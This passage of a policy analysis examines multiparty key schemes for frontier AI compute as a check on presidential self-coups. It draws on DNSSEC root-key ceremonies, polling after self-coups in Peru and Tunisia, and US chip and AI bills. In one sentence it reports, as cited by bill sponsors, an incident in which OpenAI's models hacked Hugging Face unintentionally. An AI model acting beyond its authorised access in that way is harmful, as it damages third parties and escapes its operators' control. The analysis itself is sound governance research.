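A president would probably call any refusal foreign interference. TRENDS MENA reported that Tunisia's President Saied repeatedly rejected the IMF's terms as "diktats". Cherif warned in 2021 that many Tunisians might see European sanctions as imperialist aggression, which would strengthen Saied.

One suggested answer is to let a foreign key count only towards refusal, so that no outsider could authorise computing inside the country. This is simple under default-on, where chips run unless they receive an order to stop, because the foreign holder could sign only stop orders. However, the president could still block those orders by unplugging the line.

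Under a default-off system, where chips need a signed licence to run, a foreign key holder who can block a licence can also help complete one. Refusing means withholding a signature, which matters only if that signature would have completed the licence. Designers can choose only the circumstances in which the foreign signature is decisive. For example, they could require either all four domestic keys or three of them plus the foreign one. The foreign holder could then never help fewer than three domestic holders get a licence, but could still stop a president who had captured only three.

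That rule is the same as a threshold of four out of five. If the president silenced one domestic keyholder, the foreign keyholder could block every hospital that uses the cluster. If he silenced two, nobody could use it. So making the foreign key count only towards refusal undermines the promise that its holder can never decide alone. It also would not stop the president from complaining, since refusal is what he would complain about. A threshold of three seems better unless the designers expect him to capture three domestic keys.

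A leader who stages a self-coup might also withdraw from the treaty that created the key. When Alberto Fujimori dissolved Peru's congress in 1992, his decree promised to respect the country's existing treaties, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*. He needed foreign lenders at the time. But in 1999, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights was ruling against his government, he tried to leave its jurisdiction.

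Withdrawing from the treaty would at most stop the foreign key from being used, which wouldn't help the president get a licence. He would gain only if the treaty or a national law transferred the key to his own government on withdrawal, so the rule on who inherits the key should forbid that transfer.

### Proposals for multinational control

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international inspection agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership would build large clusters and train frontier models on them. Ansari describes a proposed "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits on the number of operations with offline licences and chip registers. Like multiparty control, these proposals still lack working technology.

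Foreign-held keys would be easiest to defend in a partnership where allies had helped pay for the cluster. Those allies could reasonably ask for a vote on its use, and nobody could call it purely national infrastructure. Their keys would also give them some protection if the self-coup happened in the host country. However, the host government's troops could still seize the building, and the allies could do little about any other clusters that government owned.

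### Suppliers that can already cut off service

Some foreign governments already have power over a country's computing without holding a key. States that control exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines can block further sales. Others have influence through the companies that run data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company operates the site.

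This kind of power can work abruptly. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended the company's email and other office services. Nayara sued in Delhi, the Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions, and Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to suspend or restore the services. Microsoft had apparently suspended them in case continuing was illegal, then looked for a lawful way to resume. Adobe did much the same in 2019, when it announced that it would cut off all its customers in Venezuela, then obtained a US licence within weeks to continue serving them.

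Such cut-offs are blunt, and a company may reverse them as soon as it faces pressure from the other side. A keyholder bound by published rules would be more predictable. Christakis also stresses that sanctions have rarely stopped core digital services, so these cases don't show that a supplier would act against a self-coup.

International bodies are also vulnerable to pressure from an American president. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. According to JusticeInfo, Khan moved to a Swiss email provider, and the court still depends heavily on American technology companies. If an international body kept its signing machine with a US company, an American president could perhaps use sanctions to block the body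 from using its key.

### An ally, an international organisation or a supplier?

An ally can act fast, as the United States did in Peru, and it usually knows the country well enough to recognise a self-coup. But it has the most to lose from a quarrel with the president. If it relies on his army for its own defence, or on his police to stop migrants, it would find it hard to keep refusing him for months. Its policy may also change after its own elections.

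An international organisation can spread that cost among its members, but it needs their agreement and often gives the accused government a seat. Peru's foreign minister took part in the OAS meeting that condemned the self-coup. The OAS mission was supposed to bring Fujimori and the opposition together, but Human Rights Watch complains that the mission's own talks with him replaced that dialogue and made his rule look legitimate. An organisation could avoid some of this by fixing its rule in advance. For example, it might stop signing whenever troops prevent an elected legislature from meeting and resume only after that legislature has met freely, so a promise of future elections would not be enough. Members would still have to agree on the facts, and they would need a separate rule for a president who closed only the courts.

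A supplier of chips or chipmaking machines is the hardest of the three to ignore. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. But refusing to sell affects only future computing, because chips already in a data centre can run for years. A key would let a supplier's refusal take effect within days. Giving a supplier one of five votes would also add less foreign influence than giving one to a country that had no leverage before. But a supplier wants to keep its customers. A chip manufacturer could also secretly wire in an extra public key of its own, so a country that supplies the machines is a safer keyholder than one that makes the chips.

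An ally, an international organisation and a machine supplier could share one foreign vote, with two of the three having to sign. The president would then have to strike two quite different bargains to obtain the vote. He could offer the ally help with migration, but that would mean little to a supplier on another continent. The three would need to keep their signing systems on equipment that companies from his own country do not run.

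## Could ordinary citizens hold the keys?

A president can't dissolve the public as he can a parliament. He also has less leverage over citizens than over a foreign ally, which he could offer a deal on migration, because most citizens have no aid programme or export contract to protect. Private volunteers already help guard the cryptographic key that secures the internet's address system.

### The internet's root key

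The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so computers can check that nobody has altered an address on the way. Those signatures all depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, manages the key through an affiliate that runs a service called IANA. About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet for a "ceremony" to sign the next three months' working keys with the root key.

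IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active volunteers and 12 substitutes. The active volunteers come from 17 countries, including Chile, China and Zimbabwe. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each of the two sites, in Virginia and California, where ICANN keeps the root zone key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of a site's seven officers must take part to activate the device that stores the key. The other seven volunteers keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup copy of the key after a disaster.

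Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, anyone may apply. IANA looks for integrity, an understanding of the DNS, and a spread of countries and cultures. It runs background checks and covers travel but pays no salary. Officers may have to retire after five years, though one has served since 2010. Nobody from ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. These exclusions would suit a compute scheme, but IANA both uses the key and chooses the volunteers, and the scheme's designers should keep those roles separate.

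In February 2020 a safe's security mechanism failed, delaying a ceremony by four days. The pandemic then stopped volunteers from travelling to the April ceremony. According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), DNSSEC checks would have started failing in July if nobody had signed new keys. ICANN went ahead in California with seven people in the room and the volunteers watching online. Before the ceremony, Davies (2020) explained in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* that four volunteers were sending their credentials to four surrogates in the Los Angeles area. The surrogates were ICANN staff, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

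ICANN consulted widely and streamed the event, and there is no sign that anyone misused the key. Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a mailing list that using credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the volunteers. His worry would be justified for a compute scheme, because one organisation's staff held enough credentials to activate the key. The extra six months of signatures also resemble the stock of unused licences that a leader would want before a self-coup.

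The volunteers have no real veto even in normal times. Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box at the site, and the box contains the smart cards that activate the device. If officers are unavailable and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open. If nobody can get into either site, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere. This is sensible for the internet, which has to keep working, but a similar rule for compute would let an executive bypass citizens who refused. Both sites are also in the United States, so one government's troops could reach every box. Citizens holding compute keys would need to keep the secret material themselves.

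ICANN can at least replace the root key, whereas Petrie's design would not allow keys wired into a chip to be replaced. ICANN generated a new root key in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) states that the change went to plan, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. Two and a half years is reasonable for a planned replacement but far too long after a self-coup.

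The volunteers' task is also much easier than judging a political crisis. A retiring officer explains in LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* that officers are there to witness that staff use the key securely and follow the established protocols. They spend three or four hours comparing what they see with a public script, on a date they have known for months. Signing is nearly always the right answer. A citizen with a compute key might have to decide within days whether her president had broken the constitution, with soldiers in the streets and little reliable news, and she might expect to go to prison for refusing. More than 60 ceremonies since 2010 show that unpaid volunteers from many countries will turn up and do careful work, but no volunteer has had to do it under that kind of threat.

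### Trustees, a random panel or a mass vote

The root key is a model for a small panel of named trustees, perhaps seven respected people, four of whom must sign. Designers could instead draw a panel at random, like a jury, with perhaps 101 members serving for a year or two. Or they could let every adult vote using a digital identity, a card or phone app that proves who someone is online. In each case, the citizens together would have one of the five votes in the five-class scheme.

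Millions of people can't approve licences twice a day, so a mass vote could only decide from time to time whether a machine should keep signing them. The people who counted the votes and ran the machine would be the real keyholders. Several verifiable voting systems divide the power to decrypt the result among a few trustees, so the arrangement would again depend on a small panel.

Turnout is another problem. If a mass vote needed approval from half of all registered adults, the chips would probably stop in an ordinary year because many people don't vote. If the rule counted only votes cast, people whom the executive had jailed or disconnected would drop out of the total.

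### Who keeps the register?

Seven trustees hardly need a register. Their names can appear in a statute and in every newspaper, so an executive could not secretly add an eighth. He could still change the statute, so transferring a trustee's key should require signatures from other classes of keyholders.

A random panel must be drawn from a list of the population, which the state usually keeps. Officials could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the draw and then use random numbers that anyone can check. That would expose a rigged draw, but not a list that contained invented people. Recruitment can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members, learned that a polling company's recruiter had found seven replacements through personal contacts.

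A mass vote depends most heavily on the state's register, because the same system determines who is registered and whose card works. In November 2017 Estonia's government suspended the security certificates of about 760,000 identity cards after researchers found a flaw in their chips. The suspension was justified and cardholders could renew their certificates, but it shows that a government can disable a large share of a country's digital identities at once. An executive could do the same to voters in opposition districts the day before a vote.

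### Signing during an internet shutdown

Governments sometimes cut off the internet in a crisis, as Egypt's did for about five days in early 2011. Under a default-off system, in which compute runs only with citizens' signatures, an internet shutdown would mostly harm hospitals and other lawful users, because citizens couldn't go online to sign for anyone.

A small panel would cope best, because seven trustees can agree on a meeting place in advance, carry satellite phones and send the licences by courier. Trustees who live abroad could speak freely, but they might struggle to get a licence into a data centre surrounded by troops.

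The 101 members of a random panel would be strangers scattered across the country, and 51 of them would have to find a working connection. Town halls could have emergency radio terminals, but the police would know where the terminals were. Members could approve a small reserve of compute for hospitals in advance, though the executive might seize it.

A shutdown would end a mass vote or, worse, let the executive choose who could vote. He could restore service only in loyal regions or government offices. If the rule counted only votes cast, he could then win validly.

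### Secrecy protects both the brave and the bribed

IANA publishes its volunteers' names and countries. Colleagues and reporters will notice if a well-known trustee disappears, and a trustee who takes a bribe will find it hard to explain her sudden wealth. But the police will also know whom to arrest. Publishing names therefore suits people who already have some protection, such as a public reputation or a home abroad.

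There is a case for keeping the names of a random panel's members secret, to protect them during the crisis. Secrecy would fail if the head of government controlled the register of members, and it would also hide bribery. Bribing 51 members at $1 million each would cost $51 million, a small sum next to the billions that a frontier cluster costs, and a threshold signature would not reveal who had signed. A sealed record of each member's decisions, opened by a court a few years later, might deter some members from taking bribes without exposing anyone during the crisis. But it would also give members a reason to fear a head of government who expected to control the court by then.

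In a mass vote, a secret ballot makes bribery harder because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Voting from home weakens this protection, since the buyer can watch the voter's screen or buy her card and code. Estonia lets people vote online repeatedly and counts only the last vote, so someone who voted under pressure can change it later. In a vote on compute, this would help only if she could get away and vote again before the machine issued the licence.

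### What 101 keyholders can and cannot prevent

Suppose a random panel has 101 members and 51 must sign. If the executive has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each member, independently of the others, he will capture about 20 keys on average. His chance of reaching 51 is about one in 100 billion. A large panel looks almost perfectly safe on these assumptions.

Now add a 10 per cent chance that he controls the identity register and can use it to find members, threaten their families or reissue their credentials. If that raises his chance of capturing each member to 60 per cent, he can expect about 61 keys, and he reaches 51 with a probability of about 98 per cent. The overall risk of failure is then

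0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × (almost 0) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 per cent. The register accounts for practically all of it.

Adding members doesn't help. With 1,001 members and a threshold of 501, an executive who controlled the register would almost certainly succeed, so the overall risk would rise very slightly, to 10 per cent. An executive who expects to capture most of a small panel occasionally falls short by chance, but this hardly ever happens with a large one.

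A higher threshold helps in this example. If 71 of the 101 members had to sign, his chance of success with the register would fall to about 2 per cent, and the overall risk to about 0.2 per cent. But lawful users would also need 71 signatures. If he had captured 20 members, 81 would remain, and the hospitals' computing would stop if any 11 of them were absent.

All this assumes that the head of government can only pressure existing members. If he could also add names to the register, he could fill the panel with loyalists and reach any threshold. Separate copies of the register, held by bodies that must all approve a change, would therefore add more protection than another thousand members.

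### Would free citizens have refused?

The calculation counts every member the executive fails to capture as a refusal. The hardest objection to citizen keyholders is that many might sign willingly. In polls after the self-coups in Peru and Tunisia, large majorities supported the president.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of 5 April 1992 | Apoyo, Lima | 71% approved of dissolving congress and 89% of restructuring the courts |
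| Published 11 April 1992 | Apoyo, Peru nationwide | 80% approved of dissolving congress |
| April 1992 | Lima | 51% called the new regime democratic and 33% dictatorial |
| Late July 2021 | Emrhod Consulting, about 900 Tunisians | 87% backed Saied's measures |

The first Peruvian result comes from Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022) and the next two from Pérez Crespo (2010), in *Democracia autoritaria*. Neither gives sample sizes. Many of the polls from that month covered only Lima, where Fujimori's own approval rating rose from 53 per cent in March to 81 per cent in April. The national poll suggests Lima was not unusual, since his approval averaged 79 per cent across the regions and reached 88 per cent in Arequipa.

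Fear and censorship may have affected the answers. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994) records that the military closed a radio station after it broadcast a call for civil disobedience. Soldiers also briefly occupied the offices of *Caretas*, a leading political magazine. People who had just heard that politicians and union officials had been arrested may not have wanted to criticise the president to a stranger.

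These pressures probably don't explain the whole majority. In December 1991, before the self-coup, 67 per cent of respondents in Lima thought that congress and the courts were doing badly against the insurgency. Fujimori's approval was still above 60 per cent a year after he closed congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's Fujimori Confounds Expectations by Retaining Popular Support After Coup* (1992), the pollster Manuel Torrado said that poverty and unemployment had made the constitution seem irrelevant to most people.

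Their support was conditional. Torres (2012), in *Popularidad del autogolpe*, says later polls showed that people had approved believing the closure was temporary and that elections for a constituent assembly would follow at once. Twenty years later, 47 per cent of Peruvians thought the self-coup had been necessary, but only 37 per cent said they would approve of it if they were back in 1992.

The Tunisian poll measured opinion even earlier, when Saied had announced only a 30-day freeze and had not yet begun to rule by decree, so support for the freeze did not imply consent to everything that followed. About 30 per cent of voters took part in the July 2022 referendum on his constitution, and about 11 per cent in the parliamentary election that December. Low turnout is hard to interpret, especially when opposition parties call for a boycott, but it suggests enthusiasm had faded.

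Nobody asked Peruvians or Tunisians whether the president should have an AI workforce, and some who were glad to see parliament closed might have said no. Still, if 101 panel members decided freely and each had an 80 per cent chance of signing, a president would be almost certain to get 51 signatures and would have about a 99 per cent chance of getting 71. A mass vote would have been close to the plebiscite on his own rule that Fujimori first proposed.

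Popularity is also a poor guide to legality. In September 2019 President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Peru's congress, and the country's Constitutional Tribunal later upheld the decision. In a national survey reported by the news agency Andina, 84 per cent of Peruvians supported him and 70 per cent thought he had acted constitutionally. Peruvians thus approved of a lawful closure and an unlawful one in nearly equal numbers, so a panel that followed public opinion would have signed for both presidents.

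### The crowds in Seoul

South Koreans reacted very differently in December 2024. The day after Yoon's decree, the polling firm Realmeter surveyed 504 people and found that about 74 per cent favoured impeaching him. A free panel of 101 would almost certainly have withheld its signature. But Yoon was unpopular before he acted, and the assembly stopped him before any panel could have voted. Citizens seem most likely to refuse presidents who already have the least public support.

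The people who went to the assembly that night and blocked the soldiers didn't wait for a majority. No official had drawn up a list of them, so officers could not have found them in advance. They had volunteered, and they were probably more determined than the average citizen.

A random panel would lose that advantage. If 5,000 people had come, a panel of 101 drawn from all South Korean adults would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Designers could draw the panel from volunteers instead, but a president's supporters could volunteer too, and a well-organised party might fill the pool with them.

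Unlike a signature, a crowd can also force soldiers to decide whether to push past people standing in front of them. A crowd might have achieved little against troops more willing to shoot than those in Seoul, and it could not have stayed outside a data centre for months. Crowds can also side with the leader, as Trump's supporters did when they stormed the US Capitol.

### Higher thresholds, minority refusals and delays

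One response to the polls is to let a minority of the panel block the licence. If any 11 of the 101 members could block it, 91 would have to sign. If 80 per cent of members approved of the president, about 20 would refuse, and his chance of getting a licence would be only about half a per cent. But if each member had a 10 per cent chance of not signing because of illness, travel or an unrelated grievance, the panel would have about a 43 per cent chance of falling short of 91 signatures in an ordinary week.

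Counting only explicit refusals would solve the problem of absent members, but, like default-on, it would give the executive a reason to silence objectors. If 20 members were ready to refuse, detaining ten of them would bring the refusals below 11. To prevent this, each detained member would have to count as a refusal, and another class of keyholders would have to confirm the detentions.

Another objection is democratic. Citizens have a claim to a key because they represent the public, and that claim looks weak if 11 people can overrule 90. A defender could reply that constitutions often require more than a bare majority for major changes, and that the president can still seek such a change lawfully. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the constitution's authority, which a court could defend just as well.

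A temporary refusal is easier to justify. For example, 11 refusals could stop the large clusters for 40 days, after which a majority would decide whether to restart them. In Peru, this would have denied Fujimori the clusters for the rest of April 1992, while he was dismissing judges and prosecutors, but he would probably have regained them in May because his approval was still high. In Tunisia, Saied extended his 30-day freeze of parliament indefinitely within the 40 days, so the panel would have known before voting that he had broken his original promise. Hospitals would need their own chips and keys during the pause.

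Designers could also ask members a narrower question. The root key's volunteers vote only on whether ICANN's staff followed the script, not on whether they like ICANN. A citizen panel could similarly decide whether the elected legislature had been able to meet freely that week. A supporter of Fujimori could have admitted that it had not, but he might have been reluctant to, knowing that his answer would deny the president access to the compute. In Lima, 51 per cent of respondents were willing to call the new regime democratic while soldiers kept congress shut.

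## Who controls frontier compute now, and could an executive avoid the keyholders?

Companies own and run most frontier compute in late 2026, and no known law gives a legislature, a court or a citizen panel a key to it. National executives have considerable power over those companies. A leader blocked by keyholders could use that power to get compute elsewhere.

### Companies and the executive branch

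The owner of a data centre can cut the power or lock a tenant out. A cloud firm can close a customer's account, and an AI developer can stop serving its models to someone it distrusts. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. When several firms sell the same service, a government needs only one of them to agree to supply it.

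Chip suppliers can refuse new orders, but the US executive branch decides which foreign customers they may serve. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms while the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Congress may soon narrow that discretion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act would not limit what a president does with chips within the United States.

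Inside the United States, the executive's formal powers over AI developers are weaker. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

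On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a separate accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as participants. Sastry and colleagues suggested independent auditors as possible keyholders, but these auditors will work for the companies they check, and a nonbinding accord cannot give them the power to stop a cluster.

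### No remote lock yet

The Chip Security Act, the most prominent US bill on chip security, would not create one. It aims to catch people who smuggle advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet published the final text, so the wording could still change.

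*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the act, which covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. That version does not cover clusters in the United States, which an American president would be most likely to use. The Commerce Department would choose how to verify a chip's location, and periodic audits of the building would be enough.

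The toughest option would require the chip to answer a signal. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the query must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia H100s. The method shows roughly where a chip is but can't stop it from running, and chips in a president's own data centre would pass every check.

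Supporters of the bill say on an advocacy page, *The Chip Security Act*, that it explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause they quote only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring one, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the bill would also have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including a kill switch. That assessment could be the first official step towards an off-switch like Petrie's, although the department would presumably consider one for export control, not to restrain presidents.

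Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argues that both are bad ideas. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the company's opposition partly to fear of losing foreign customers' trust. Chipmakers may also call a requirement impossible when they simply don't want it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking is much simpler than building thousands of locks into a chip, so his account is weak evidence about whether Nvidia could make an off-switch.

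### Three bills with one keyholder

Congress is also considering direct controls on AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three has become law.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
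| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders to halt models | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Covers advanced models only |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

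Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They also say the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies may already be waiting for approval that the law does not require.

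These bills address dangerous AI, and it makes sense to have an official who can act within hours to stop it. After a self-coup, the same official would be a weak check, because the president appoints the Commerce Secretary and can dismiss him. The emergency power resembles a default-on scheme with one keyholder, whose key the executive captures on the first day. The president could then leave his own systems running and halt those used by journalists, opposition parties or defiant states.

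The secretary would face some limits. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency authority as targeted, limited to serious and immediate danger, and subject to due process. All three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. But due process depends on courts that a self-coup may close, and a state law cannot stop a federal cluster the way a missing signature could.

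A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. The president also appoints that department's head, so moving the power there would not make it more independent. Congress could require a judge or a second body to countersign any order lasting more than a few days, which would keep the fast response and add a keyholder.

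### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Refusing the executive is already risky for a company. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

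The government's concern is real, since no army wants a supplier that can change or withdraw a system during a war. But a compute key exists so that someone outside the executive can withhold a system. If a supplier's influence over its own product counts as a security risk, a judge's power to stop a military cluster would seem to count too. Keyholders would have a stronger position if Congress had created their keys by statute, because the executive would then be objecting to a law and not to a contractor's terms.

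A designation of this kind can lose a company customers, but it does not give the government the company's models or computers. It works as pressure because a company needs revenue and answers to investors. The constitution, by contrast, forbids cutting federal judges' salaries while they serve. Companies' exposure to financial pressure is a strong reason not to give compute keys to AI developers or cloud firms. The executive could punish a refusal without soldiers, through procurement decisions that look lawful, and the firm might wait months for a court to rule on whether he had exceeded his powers.

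Companies would matter in a key scheme even if they held no keys, because they would still operate the clusters. A firm that feared losing federal contracts might agree to move government work onto machines outside the scheme.

### Ordering the operators to carry on

Presidents have seized private industry before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, and they did so under protest. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he returned them.

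The ruling is a landmark check on presidential power, but it came 55 days after Truman's order. Truman left the courts open and obeyed them. An executive staging a self-coup could issue a similar order to data-centre operators and close the court before it could rule. Under today's arrangements, he would then control everything he needed, including the machines, the passwords and the staff who know how to use them.

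If the chips were locked, an executive who seized the data centers would still need the keyholders' signatures to use them. An emergency order would therefore defeat company control much more easily than a key scheme. The executive could still make it a crime to refuse to sign, or order cloud firms to hand over any unlocked machines.

### New keyholders for new chips

A decree naming new keyholders would not change the keys wired into chips already in service. But the manufacturer has to choose which public keys to put into next year's chips, and would probably follow whatever law was in force. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and all the new chips accept only keys held by the president's nominees. He would control half of the country's computing power a year after the decree, and three-quarters after two years. The lawful holders' keys would then work on only the remaining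 quarter.

To prevent this, manufacturers could refuse to make each new batch of chips until existing keyholders had approved the list for that batch. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so a president could not simply send troops to the production line. But he could threaten to block the manufacturer from his country's market. The manufacturer would then have to decide whose approval was lawful, much as a foreign keyholder would.

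### Exempt clusters

An executive could avoid the keyholders more easily if the original law had exempted government clusters. Defence and intelligence agencies would almost certainly ask for an exemption, and legislators may see good reasons to grant it. The danger depends on how much work the exempt machines can do.

Forethought assumes that an H100 can carry out 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work. An exempt cluster of 10,000 H100s would then perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Forethought cites estimates that a human brain uses the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If future AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the cluster could do the work of roughly 80 to 800,000 people working around the clock.

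A president could hardly staff one office with 80 workers, but with 800,000 he could replace the civil service of a medium-sized country. Forethought thinks the higher end more plausible, partly because AI may become more efficient than the brain. The range is too wide for anyone to set a size limit for exempt clusters with confidence yet. A president might also expand the exemption by renting part of a private data centre and declaring it a government facility. Counting exempt chips and letting a legislative committee inspect the count would at least reveal this.

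### Older chips without locks

Today's frontier clusters would also be exempt in practice, because none of their chips are known to contain multiparty locks. If locked chips became common in the first half of the 2030s, as Ansari's timetable suggests, and chips last five years, as Petrie assumes, the last unlocked ones could stay in use for another five years after that. A determined government could keep unlocked clusters running longer by replacing failed chips with second-hand ones.

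Experience with exports suggests that registering and retiring unlocked chips, the usual answer, would be difficult. Dorsey complains that the United States has no idea where its most strategically important chips go, and Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether buyers unlawfully rerouted some of Nvidia's chips. If a government struggles to find smuggled chips, keyholders would struggle even more to find chips that the government itself was hiding. The Chip Security Act would give the tracking data to the Commerce Department, so keyholders would need their own copy of any domestic register.

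### When the same AI needs fewer chips

Falling compute needs would make any unlocked machines more useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed Forethought assumes, 10,000 unlocked H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days.

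This is a problem for schemes that require signatures only above a certain amount of training compute. If multiparty control had applied only to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the keyholders would have had no say over most of the year's Claude models. Sastry and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2024. They listed the limits of compute governance, including progress in algorithms and hardware and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute, and recommended revising the controls periodically.

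An earlier paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 in a year and fewer than 500 in three years. The compute needed to run the model might not fall as fast. Still, an executive who waited a few years could probably train a model as capable as today's best on machines that no keyholder controlled.

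How much falling compute requirements weaken the keyholders depends on what the executive wants the AI to do. If today's models can already process arrest warrants or sort informers' reports, a small unlocked cluster may soon be enough for a modest amount of such work. Replacing hundreds of thousands of officials is harder, because he would need enough chips to run many copies at once. If his plan depends on having better AI than everyone else, lower compute requirements also help his opponents, while the companies and foreign states with large clusters move further ahead. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Keys would therefore remain more useful against an executive who wants a decisive advantage than against one who wants to automate routine administrative work.

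### Would any government install the keys?

A leader who already intends a self-coup has no reason to adopt a scheme that could stop him, so the leaders willing to adopt one may be those a country least needs to restrain. Forethought gives several reasons to think safeguards would still help.

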